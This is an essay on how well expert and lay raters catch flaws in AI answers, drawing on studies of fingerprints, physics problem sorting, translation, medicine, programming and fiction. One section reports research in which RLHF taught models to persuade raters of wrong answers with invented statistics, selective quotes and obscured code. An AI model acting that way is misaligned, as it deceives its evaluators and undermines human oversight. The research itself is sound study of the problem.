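Fingerprint examiners face a problem similar to detecting subtle flaws. They compare a print from a crime scene with a suspect's print, and the difficult cases are prints from two different people that look very similar. Tangen, Thompson and McCarthy (2011), in *Identifying Fingerprint Expertise*, pointed out that nobody had run a properly controlled experiment on how accurate examiners are. They gave qualified examiners and novices pairs of prints with known answers, including 12 similar pairs that did not match.

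Novices wrongly called 55% of these lookalikes a match. The examiners did so in 3 out of 444 judgements, or 0.7%.

The examiners were cautious, since their mistakes were mostly failures to recognise a true match, but a stricter criterion alone cannot explain such a large gap in false-alarm rates. To cut false alarms from 55% to 0.7% through caution alone, a novice would have to move the criterion by about 2.6 standard deviations. A novice who had been recognising 75% of true matches would then recognise only about 3%. The examiners were far more accurate than the novices overall, so they must also have had much greater sensitivity.

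The researchers warn against reading 0.7% as the error rate of fingerprint identification in general. The result is more useful as a comparison between the two groups. Later work from the same laboratory suggests that examiners' skill lies mainly in rejecting lookalikes, and testing them on easy pairs would have hidden much of that skill. Similarly, if a company tests its raters with obviously bad answers, lay raters and experts could both do well, and the company might conclude that it doesn't need experts.

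Radiologists can do something similar very quickly. *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which radiologists saw a medical image for half a second or less. After seeing a chest X-ray for 200 milliseconds, they could say whether it was abnormal with 70% accuracy. They also did better than chance with mammograms of a healthy breast when the patient had cancer in the other one, even though the image showed no lesion. Researchers disagree about whether this first impression includes the abnormality's location or is only a sense that something is wrong.

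None of this makes radiologists better at looking in general. DiGirolamo and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists were no better than novices at finding Waldo in crowded cartoon scenes. Musicians' expertise is similarly limited. In *Music-reading expertise alters visual spatial resolution for musical notation*, experts needed to see a sequence of four notes for about 0.47 seconds to match it, while novices needed 1.28 seconds. With four letters, both groups needed less than a quarter of a second, and the experts had no reliable advantage.

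Cars provide a third example. In *Perceptual expertise improves category detection in natural scenes*, Reeder, Stein and Peelen (2015) tested how well 34 self-described car experts could tell similar models apart. Their scores (d′) ranged from −0.34 to 4.74, so some could not do it at all. The participants then looked for cars or people in photographs shown for 67 milliseconds. Those who were better at telling models apart were also better at finding cars (a correlation of 0.58). The correlation with finding people was only 0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

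If expertise in reading is equally narrow, a statistician who catches the error in Answer B may be no better than anyone else at catching a wrong drug dose. In that case, hiring generally observant people would not solve the developer's problem, though they would presumably miss fewer broken links.

### Sorting physics problems

*Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, by Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), is the most relevant of the classic studies for judging AI answers, because the most important feature of a physics problem is often not visible. While birds and fingerprints have visible features, the wording of a textbook physics problem often doesn't mention the law that solves it.

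Eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course each sorted 24 problems into piles by how they would solve them, without using pencil and paper. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. Both nearly reproduced their own piles when they sorted the problems again, so the undergraduates were not sorting at random.

The undergraduates and doctoral students sorted the problems into very different piles. All eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating discs, and seven paired two about blocks on a slope. They explained these pairings as "rotational things" and "blocks on inclined planes". The doctoral students paired problems that shared no objects or keywords. Six of the eight grouped two problems because both can be solved with conservation of energy, and six grouped another two because both require Newton's second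 law.

Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the same objects could appear with different physical laws. In one pair, the two problems were identical except for the question at the end, which changed the law needed. One undergraduate sorted the new problems entirely by their surface features. He labelled two of them "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy, although both required conservation of momentum. A physics professor agreed with the researchers' classification on 19 of the 20 problems. Each result comes from one person, so the results illustrate the difference but don't measure its size.

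A reader can make a mistake much like the undergraduate's with the checkout pair. A reader who sorts answers by vocabulary will see the p-value in Answer B and group that answer with sound statistical advice.

Chi and colleagues asked two physicists and two students to think aloud as they read physics problems, to see how they got from the wording to the relevant law. The students said they relied on things named in the problem, such as friction or gravity. The physicists relied on descriptions they had worked out for themselves, such as "a before and after situation" or "no external forces". Chi and colleagues call these descriptions second-order features.

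One of the problems involves a block of mass M that falls from a height X onto a spring, and asks how far the spring compresses at most. On reading that the block is "dropped" from a height, one physicist immediately suspected conservation of energy. She then looked for what this law requires, namely a clear start and end and no energy lost on the way. The phrase about maximum compression supplied the end. If the spring compresses by a distance s, the energy that the falling block loses equals the energy that the spring stores:

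$$Mg(X+s)=\tfrac{1}{2}ks^2$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $k$ is the stiffness of the spring. A student who read the same problem thought of a formula for gravity and a formula for springs, noticed that both contained a force, and set the two equal. This gives $Mg=ks$. The height has dropped out, so the spring would compress by the same amount whether the block fell from an inch above it or from a rooftop. The formulas are both correct, and each matches a word in the problem, but together they answer a different question (where the block would sit once it had come to rest).

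Surface features can mislead experts too. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, a later study of mechanics problems, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that experts mostly judged by the underlying principle, but surface similarity clearly made their judgements worse. A statistician who rates answers all day may also sometimes rate one too highly because it has a friendly opening.

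### From images to text

One objection is that finding the error in Answer B requires inference, so experiments on perception are irrelevant. A novice comparing two fingerprints may not notice the detail that separates them, but anyone who can read English can read "stop once p falls below 0.05". To see the mistake, the reader has to work out how checking the results every day affects the test.

The physics study suggests that the objection is right about how experts do it, but that this makes little difference to what lay raters miss. In a separate test, Chi and colleagues asked eight experts and eight novices to circle the words that helped them judge each problem's difficulty. The two groups circled largely the same words, and the novices had chosen nearly all of the experts' words. The physicists inferred more from these words, while the students, without those inferences, relied on the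 problems' surface features. A lay rater could likewise pay full attention to the stopping rule and still judge the answer by its tone.

Kellman and Massey would reject the division between perception and inference. They argue that perception itself picks up abstract relationships, and that much of what looks like mathematical thinking is a trained way of seeing. Others would say this stretches the word "perception". For choosing raters, the label matters far less than whether a rater who has read an explanation of optional stopping can then spot it in a new answer. An explanation may not always be enough, since the algebra pupils knew the rules but were slow to see where they applied.

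The evidence that experts recognise a problem at a glance is weaker for text than for images. In the first sorting task, the physicists were slower than the undergraduates, taking 45 seconds per problem compared with 30, perhaps because they had to work out the law before choosing a pile. But one of the physicists who thought aloud named a possible law after reading, on average, about a fifth of each problem. The two results are compatible if experts form a hypothesis early and then check it. A company that pays raters by the task should not assume that experts will be faster.

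Goldstone's result about boundaries is harder to apply to written answers. One could copy his design with 16 checkout answers that combine four degrees of friendliness with four thresholds for stopping, say 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005 at each of ten daily looks. The boundary between unsound and sound advice would lie between 0.02 and 0.01. Sorting the squares enabled people to detect a difference they had previously missed, whereas a lay rater can already see that 0.02 and 0.01 differ but doesn't know that the difference matters. The rater needs to know that there is a boundary and roughly where it lies, so sharper perception is only an analogy here.

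Some evidence suggests that expertise affects abstract categories differently. Tanaka and Taylor mention a 1984 study in which Murphy and Wright found that experienced clinical psychologists' categories of patients overlapped more than beginners' did. Perhaps experience teaches clinicians that real patients do not fall into neat groups. If so, experts may have distinct categories in subjects where the mistakes are well defined, such as statistics, and more overlapping ones for something like advice on a difficult conversation.

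### Readers who recognise AI writing

More direct evidence about text comes from studies of how well people tell AI writing from human writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had people label 300 non-fiction articles as human-written or AI-generated. A majority vote of five people who often used language models for their own writing was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or otherwise altered to avoid detection. These readers relied partly on words that AI models overuse and partly on broader qualities such as formality and originality.

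The majority vote slightly overstates how accurate the individual readers were. If five readers make mistakes independently, each needs to be right only about 93% of the time for the majority to get one article in 300 wrong. An individual accuracy of 93% is still extremely good. The readers' skill also looks like perceptual learning in Gibson's sense, because they had read a great deal of AI text and had come to notice features that most readers miss.

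*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to distinguish AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Researchers concluded in 17 of the studies that people could not do this reliably, and in only six that they could. Nearly half of the studies tested professionals on material from their own work. Forty-five psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice on mental health from expert advice. Twenty oral and maxillofacial surgeons identified the author of a manuscript correctly 54% of the time. University lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones.

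The review probably understates what a few of the professionals could do. Ramos calculated the uncertainty of each result from the number of raters, regardless of how many texts each rater judged. In one study, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Because there were only two raters, Ramos's method gives a range of roughly 33% to 100%, so the result does not count as clearly above chance. But most of the other results for text are so close to 50% that a better method would not change the general picture.

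Differences in practice may explain why professionals fail at this task and frequent ChatGPT users succeed. Surgeons have years of practice at surgery, but they have rarely had to tell AI manuscripts from human ones, and they rarely find out whether they guessed correctly. Frequent ChatGPT users have practised on the kind of text being judged. The results fit the idea that expertise is as narrow in reading as it is with cars and musical notes, but they don't prove it, because the studies also differed in text length, AI models and instructions.

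Instructions can matter a lot. In one small study in Ramos's review, participants who had been told that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't. Many readers may be able to detect something but not use that ability until they're given a reason to be suspicious. A rater asked only which checkout answer is better has no particular reason to suspect the stopping rule.

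However, recognising who wrote a text is different from finding its flaws. A language model can give sound advice about a checkout test, while a human consultant can recommend peeking. A peer reviewer who cannot tell that an AI wrote an abstract may still notice that its conclusion doesn't follow from its data. The failures in Ramos's review are therefore weak evidence against using domain experts to find errors, and the success of the ChatGPT users is equally weak evidence that they would be good at it. Recognising AI text may not help at all with preference data, because a language model often wrote both answers and the rater still has to choose between them.

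The AI-writing studies show that practice can make readers sensitive to features of prose that others miss, but these features, such as word choice and formality, are superficial. Only the physics study shows experts judging written material by something deeper, and most of its detailed results come from a few people. Ramos also notes that evaluators in several studies, including surgeons and members of admissions committees, thought the AI-generated documents were better than the human ones. Their professional training had not kept them from being swayed by polished writing.

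Lay raters of text have one advantage over novices with fingerprints, because they can look things up. They can settle doubts about the stopping rule in a few minutes, but only if they have those doubts to begin with.

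## Factual and technical errors that raters miss

Researchers can measure how often raters miss errors by comparing their verdicts with an answer key. Translation has no answer key because a sentence can have many good translations, so researchers can instead ask professionals to mark every error. Both kinds of study often give some idea of why a rater missed an error. The rater may have lacked the knowledge to recognise it, the time to check for it, or the attention to notice it.

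### Readers and programmers on a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) examines whether RLHF makes a model's answers more accurate or only more convincing. The models it tested are long out of date, but its design is still useful because it compares human verdicts with an answer key before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct, after seeing a model's argument for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words. The readers were all native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who had worked without a time limit. In the programming task, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether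 a Python program solved a given problem, and they could run their own tests. The key was a set of about 34 tests per problem.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two chatbots. There was too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They did this to imitate the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

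| | Reading, reward from similar judgements | Reading, reward from general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Incorrect answers accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases.

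An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. If the model was right about half of the time, the figures imply that readers accepted about 55% of its correct answers and 41% of its incorrect ones before training, and about 48% and 65% after training. (This calculation is rough because the two published rates come from different sets of questions and "not sure" counted as a rejection.) After training, readers were more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one, as are the raters drawn to Answer B's polish.

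The trained reading model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations. Its arguments were also consistent, whereas the earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so the raters had to rely on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed all of them. On one problem, the earlier model's incorrect program passed 58% of the full set of tests, but its clear structure let the raters see which condition it had missed. The trained model's program passed only 33% of the full set, but it passed all three tests the raters wrote, and they judged it correct.

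The readers had three minutes for a passage that takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and they used all of it. This limit was the same before and after the model was trained, so it can't explain the increase in errors by itself. It probably made the readers depend on the model's argument, which training then made more persuasive. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

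Wen and colleagues ran a control that counts against another possible explanation, that the models were too small to learn to be right. With only 7 billion parameters, they may have been able to earn more reward only by sounding right. In the control, the researchers used the answer key as the reward and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Accuracy rose, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. Raters also accepted incorrect answers much less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. So the models could become more accurate when the reward required it. The control doesn't show what a larger model would do. Such a model might find more of the right answers but also argue better for the wrong ones.

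The role of expertise is harder to judge, because Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different ability. The reading questions needed no special knowledge. The students knew Python, and the researchers had already dropped half of the 20 recruits for cheating or carelessness in a practice round. An experienced engineer might still have understood more of the code in ten minutes. The programming result comes from ten people and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), although nine of them made more mistakes after the model was trained.

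In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect the same problem with AI agents that do safety research. They argue that training on human approval concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The programming task is a small example, since the students often began by looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model made fewer such mistakes.

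### Errors that anyone could have checked

Raters also miss errors they have the knowledge and time to find. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 everyday questions, sometimes with deliberate mistakes. One answer with major errors recommended dealing with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The raters were 377 workers on Mechanical Turk and 20 "experts", whose qualification was a master's degree from an English-speaking country. Wu and Aji gave each type of answer an Elo rating, the kind of score that ranks chess players. The ratings imply that the experts would choose a correct answer over one with several major errors 83% of the time, counting a tie as half, while the crowdworkers would do so only 59% of the time. The crowdworkers even rated long answers with major errors above short correct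 ones. Nobody needs a degree to have doubts about the coffee, so the crowdworkers mainly lacked attention, or a reason to pay it. (The experts judged only 200 pairs, so their figure is less certain.)

An answer's tone can also make its errors less noticeable. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models write in different styles, including authoritative and cautious ones. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the resulting news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For comparison, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples.

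The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was wider for assertive answers and narrower for cautious ones. The crowdworkers thought that cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers in the models' normal style, but the researchers found that they contained fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Hosking and colleagues are right to put "expert" in quotation marks when they describe their own labels, because they were not specialists in the subjects of the answers and had a hypothesis about the result. But they found more errors than the crowdworkers did without special training, which suggests that the crowdworkers mostly lacked effort.

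When a related experiment paired an answer with one that belonged to a different prompt, the crowdworkers rated the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, so they weren't simply careless. But they also judged misplaced answers to be less factual, even though whether a statement is true doesn't depend on the question. Raters' general impression of an answer seems to affect how they judge its details. If so, asking them to score the accuracy of Answer B separately may not help much, because their good impression of its style will raise that score too.

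Evaluators in the more recent *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied on similar cues. They assessed several language models over three rounds and depended heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. They also described the mental effort as overwhelming, and it probably made them depend on these cues even more.

### Translators and crowdworkers

Knowledge matters more in translation, because a fluent sentence can mean something different from the original. In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. They based this claim on ratings by bilingual crowdworkers who saw one sentence at a time. Two groups soon re-examined the same translations.

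*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) compared two professional translators with three bilingual researchers who had no translation qualifications. Both groups ranked a human translation and machine translations from Microsoft and Google, and could see the neighbouring sentences. For articles originally written in Chinese, the professionals placed the human translation clearly ahead of Microsoft's, by 1.05 points on the study's scale. The researchers placed it 0.38 points ahead, a difference that was not statistically significant.

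Toral and colleagues think that people without translation training overlook subtleties and so are more lenient with machines. That is plausible, but the groups were tiny and also differed in native language. All three researchers were native Chinese speakers, while one of the two professionals was a native English speaker and may have been more sensitive to awkward English.

Professional knowledge was not enough in the other study, *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018), which recruited only professional translators, with an average of almost 14 years' experience. When the translators compared single sentences with the Chinese original, they preferred the human version in 86 of 189 decisions, leaving out ties, which is no better than the crowdworkers had done. When they compared whole articles, they preferred the human version in 104 of 178 decisions,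 a statistically significant preference.

One article was about an app that the human translator always called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Translators who rated one sentence at a time couldn't notice this inconsistency, however expert or attentive they were, because they didn't see the other names.

For some years afterwards, organisers of translation competitions still relied on judges who weren't translators. According to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), crowdworkers supplied about two thirds of the judgements at the main annual competition in 2019, and researchers in machine translation supplied the rest.

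*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) showed how much this choice could matter. Professional translators marked each error in translations from the 2020 competition, along with its severity. A major error generally carried a penalty of five points and a minor error one point. Separate groups of crowdworkers and professionals also rated the translations on the same scale from 0 to 6, with the rest of the document available. The table shows four of the ten Chinese-to-English translations, with each one's rank among the ten in brackets.

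| Translation | Crowdworkers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Error points per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans, a machine system | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) | 5.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP, a machine system | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) | 5.34 (7th) |

The crowdworkers gave all ten translations nearly the same score and ranked a machine translation first. The professionals found a clear gap between the human and machine translations, whether they rated the translations or marked the errors. The crowd's scores were noisier because each segment had one crowd rating and three professional ratings. But each score in the table is an average over 2,000 segments, which should remove most of that noise.

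Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. Linguists produced one of the English-to-German translations by paraphrasing as freely as they could. Professionals ranked it above every machine system, but crowdworkers ranked it fifth, behind two of them. Many automatic measures already matched the professionals' ranking better than the crowdworkers did.

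The professionals' advantage required a lot of annotation. Freitag and colleagues estimate that professionals would have to mark 951 segments per system for English to German, and 3,720 for Chinese to English, to reproduce the full ranking of the systems reliably.

### Experts on long answers

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields, including biology, law and economics, to compare paragraph-length answers to questions from Reddit. People wrote some of the answers and GPT-3 wrote the others. The specialists took 15 to 30 minutes per question and explained each choice in writing.

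The researchers compared 50 of these explanations with 50 comments by crowdworkers who had rated answers from WebGPT, an earlier model that could search the web. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was the deciding factor for the specialists 12 times and for the crowdworkers 6 times, while the crowdworkers cared more about whether an answer was concise and specific. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor for both groups, which named it equally often.

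These counts probably exaggerate the difference. The two groups judged different questions, and the specialists' explanations were about three times as long, so they had more room to mention accuracy. There was no answer key either, so the counts show what raters paid attention to and not whether they were right. (The specialists often disagreed about which answer was better.)

The individual examples are more convincing. One answer about blood clots implied that blood thinners break clots down, which the specialist knew was false. In a comparison of two answers about baldness, the specialist pointed out that both left out genetics, a major cause. The WebGPT crowdworkers mostly checked whether source documents supported an answer's statements, which is a reasonable way to catch false statements but a poor way to find omissions. If an answer to the checkout question left out when to stop the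 test, a lay rater could look up every sentence and find nothing wrong.

Later researchers asked experts to identify the errors. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), experts marked the faulty parts of answers to 698 questions, though "expert" here could mean someone in their twenties with an undergraduate degree in the subject. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), domain experts reviewed AI answers about scholarly papers, and many found answers that got basic scientific principles wrong or confused technical concepts. For a question about how newer studies differed from older ones, the model listed generic contrasts. A reader who didn't know the paper would have little reason to object, but the answer missed the paper's main advance in method.

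### Physicians and programmers since 2025

Newer studies in medicine and programming have mostly tested people with relevant training, and they miss many errors too. In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and that 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors. According to Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error.

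The physicians presumably knew enough medicine to recognise most of these errors, so they probably missed them because they weren't reading closely. The drafts were supposed to save effort, and 80% of the physicians agreed that they did. Most of the drafts were also fine, which gives a reader little reason to examine the next one closely.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) provides better evidence that knowledge alone does not protect a reader from errors. Forty-six physicians answered medical questions first on their own and then with advice from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and helpful changes of mind outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. But in the harmful changes, physicians abandoned correct answers they had given without help. Physicians resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it came without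 a supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one.

Citations also helped. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it had a supporting citation and 34% of the time when it did not. But the true effect of citations could be smaller, because the physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the advice, and those who already found the advice convincing may have judged its source more generously.

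*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions (statements about what should be true when a program runs). The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both.

The 49% looks like guessing, but it isn't. The programmers rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and only 26% of the correct ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.3. So they had a weak ability to tell the two apart and tended to accept what they saw. Low-quality explanations of the assertions reduced their accuracy and made them more confident. (Reviewers in other fields are also reluctant to object. Experts in *EduPanel* (2026) caught 44% of the errors planted in an AI's ratings of teaching videos, with 10% false alarms.)

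Greater skill does seem to help programmers spot a model's errors. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) compared programmers fixing bugs with and without help from GPT-4o mini, a small model even then. The researchers used mathematical proof to check whether each fix met the program's specification, which is about as reliable as a check can be. Experts could often tell when the model's suggestions were wrong and ignored them, whereas novices were at serious risk of failing. The sample was small.

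Patients have less knowledge to rely on than physicians do. Participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) rated even low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers on measures including validity and trustworthiness. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) compared how five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from several chatbots. Lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. With Gemini, lay people tended to put more trust in the answers that physicians rated as more accurate. Neither pattern is firm with so few raters, but together they suggest that how well lay impressions track accuracy depends partly on how the model writes.

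### When lay raters do well

Lay raters can be very accurate when they have the relevant text in front of them and read it carefully. In *LongEval* (2023), researchers planted errors in summaries and asked two groups to detect them. Freelancers from Upwork with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, while Mechanical Turk workers with good records on the site were right 62% of the time. Research on summaries has often found crowdworkers unreliable, and *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites studies in which their ratings did not correlate with experts' at all.

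The freelancers probably did better because they read more carefully, so a developer who had tested only the first group might have wrongly concluded that the task needed specialists.

Crowdworkers also used to do well at judging translations. Läubli and colleagues mention two earlier studies, from 2009 and 2017, in which crowdworkers' combined ratings were very similar to those of "experts". The experts built translation systems and were not necessarily translators, so the standard may have been low. The systems were also much worse then, and their errors were easier to see. As systems became more fluent, the remaining errors became harder for untrained people to notice. Language models have become more fluent too, so a crowd that could rate the chatbots of 2022 may not be able to rate current ones.

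*But it sounded confident*, a recent medical study, is more encouraging. Its participants read a chatbot's advice about various symptoms and often, though not always, recognised when it was inaccurate. Accuracy affected their trust more than anything else did. The researchers wrote confident and tentative versions of the advice, but the tone made little difference, which seems to contradict Hosking and colleagues. However, participants tended to think that the chatbot sounded confident in both versions, so the experiment reveals little about how people respond to an answer that really does sound unsure. People also have some experience of common symptoms and may know when a doctor would tell them to come in, whereas few shop owners have comparable experience of p-values.

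## Writing quality and the different standards of trained and lay readers

Fiction has no answer key, so it is harder to say what a lay reader who likes a poor paragraph has got wrong. Someone who accepts the stopping rule in Answer B has made a mistake. But when a lay reader enjoys a simile that a novelist finds trite, they may differ in perception, because the reader missed something the novelist noticed, or in standards, because the reader noticed the same thing and liked it.

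As with the checkout pair, people's choices alone rarely show which it is. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, describe the value that reader $j$ finds in text $i$ as a weighted sum of the text's features:

$$U_j(x_i)=\sum_f w_{jf}\,x_{if}$$

Here $x_{if}$ is the amount of feature $f$ in the text, and $w_{jf}$ is how much that feature matters to the reader. If one feature is the number of clichés, a reader who doesn't notice them has a weight of zero for that feature, and so does a reader who notices them but doesn't care. A preference for clichéd writing is more informative, because readers who have it must be noticing either the clichés or something that tends to come with them, such as an easy rhythm.

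### Imitations of fifty authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared how trained and general readers judged the same texts. Three language models and writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitated 50 admired authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Both groups received the same instructions, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the excerpt should cover.

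Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt, in random order and without labels, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in voice and style. The 28 trained readers had written the human excerpts, though nobody judged their own work. The 516 general readers had college degrees but no special training in writing.

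The researchers also fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, by training a separate version further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Each version learned to write a passage from a summary of that passage. The researchers left the passages that the writers and models had to imitate out of the training data.

The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt.

| AI excerpt from | Better written: trained | Better written: general | Closer in style: trained | Closer in style: general |
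|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% | 38% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues summarise these preferences as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 75% chance has odds of 3. Their ratio divides the odds that readers choose the AI excerpt by the odds that they choose the human one. Since choosing one excerpt means rejecting the other, this equals

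$$\text{OR}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of choices that go to the AI excerpt. A ratio of 1 means no preference. For writing quality, with the three prompted models combined, the ratio was 0.13 among trained readers and 1.82 among general readers.

The squaring makes the preferences look stronger than they were. The researchers describe the trained readers' preference for human excerpts as six- to eightfold, but a ratio of 0.13 means these readers chose the human excerpt about 73% of the time, or 2.7 times as often as the AI one. A ratio of 1.82 means general readers chose the AI excerpt about 57% of the time.

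The two groups also differed in how much their members agreed with one another. The researchers measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects the agreement rate for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

κ measures how much two readers agree beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On writing quality, it was 0.41 for trained readers and 0.08 for general readers. Two readers who each pick the human excerpt 73% of the time would agree on about 60% of pairs by chance. If the researchers calculated κ from choices between human and AI text, trained readers agreed on about 77% of pairs, and general readers agreed on about 55%, when chance would give 51%.

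General readers therefore agreed on little beyond a slight preference for the AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this to people's diverse tastes, which is plausible, but inattention could explain some of the disagreement. Trained readers earned $75 for judging ten pairs on quality, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but reading two full-length excerpts takes more than three minutes at an ordinary pace. They also required a written reason for each choice and checked for generic or off-topic answers, which should have caught the most careless readers.

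All three models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Even with these models, the trained readers' preference depended on the model. They chose Claude's excerpts 43% of the time, which is statistically compatible with no preference. Some more recent evidence supports the general readers' lean. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text.

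### The reasons readers gave

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examines the reasons readers wrote for their preferences. This companion study used the same excerpts and the same 28 trained readers, with 131 lay judges, so it adds detail but isn't an independent replication. By majority vote, the trained readers preferred the human excerpt to the prompted model's in 82.7% of pairs. This figure is higher than the 73% above because it counts each pair by majority vote.

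Lay judges mostly wrote that a text flowed well or was clear, well organised and easy to follow. They often called a passage moving or beautiful without saying why. Trained readers wrote longer explanations, 126 words on average compared with 79, and quoted more lines. They discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and they objected when a text explained too much.

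In one pair, a character emails his family and colleagues to tell them he is gay, and their reaction is anticlimactic. The prompted GPT-4o wrote that the following weeks "stretched out like an overcooked spaghetti noodle". All three trained readers preferred the human version, and two of them specifically criticized the spaghetti simile. They also disliked the ending, which restated what had just happened.

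The fine-tuned model's version of the same scene had a rambling, profane narrator. A trained reader praised this voice because it conveyed the character's own way of speaking. A lay judge found the passage hard to grasp, had to reread it, and chose the human version for its simple language. Both noticed that the narrator sounded conversational, but they disagreed about whether this was good. The lay judge's choice also shows that the lay preference is for clarity rather than for AI text as such.

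Another lay judge asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long". Wallace is known for very long sentences. The judge noticed the length but either didn't know it was part of Wallace's style or didn't care.

The wording of the task may have encouraged lay judges to value smoothness. Their instructions were to choose the better-written excerpt, considering coherence, fluency and effectiveness. Someone who picks the text that is easier to follow is following at least the first two criteria.

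Trained readers can also judge by readability. In interviews a few weeks later, the researchers showed 21 of the writers which AI excerpts they had preferred. One said they had looked "primarily for just readability" and worried that they had chosen what was easy over what was new. This suggests that a reader's standard can depend on the task as well as on training.

### Three explanations for the disagreement

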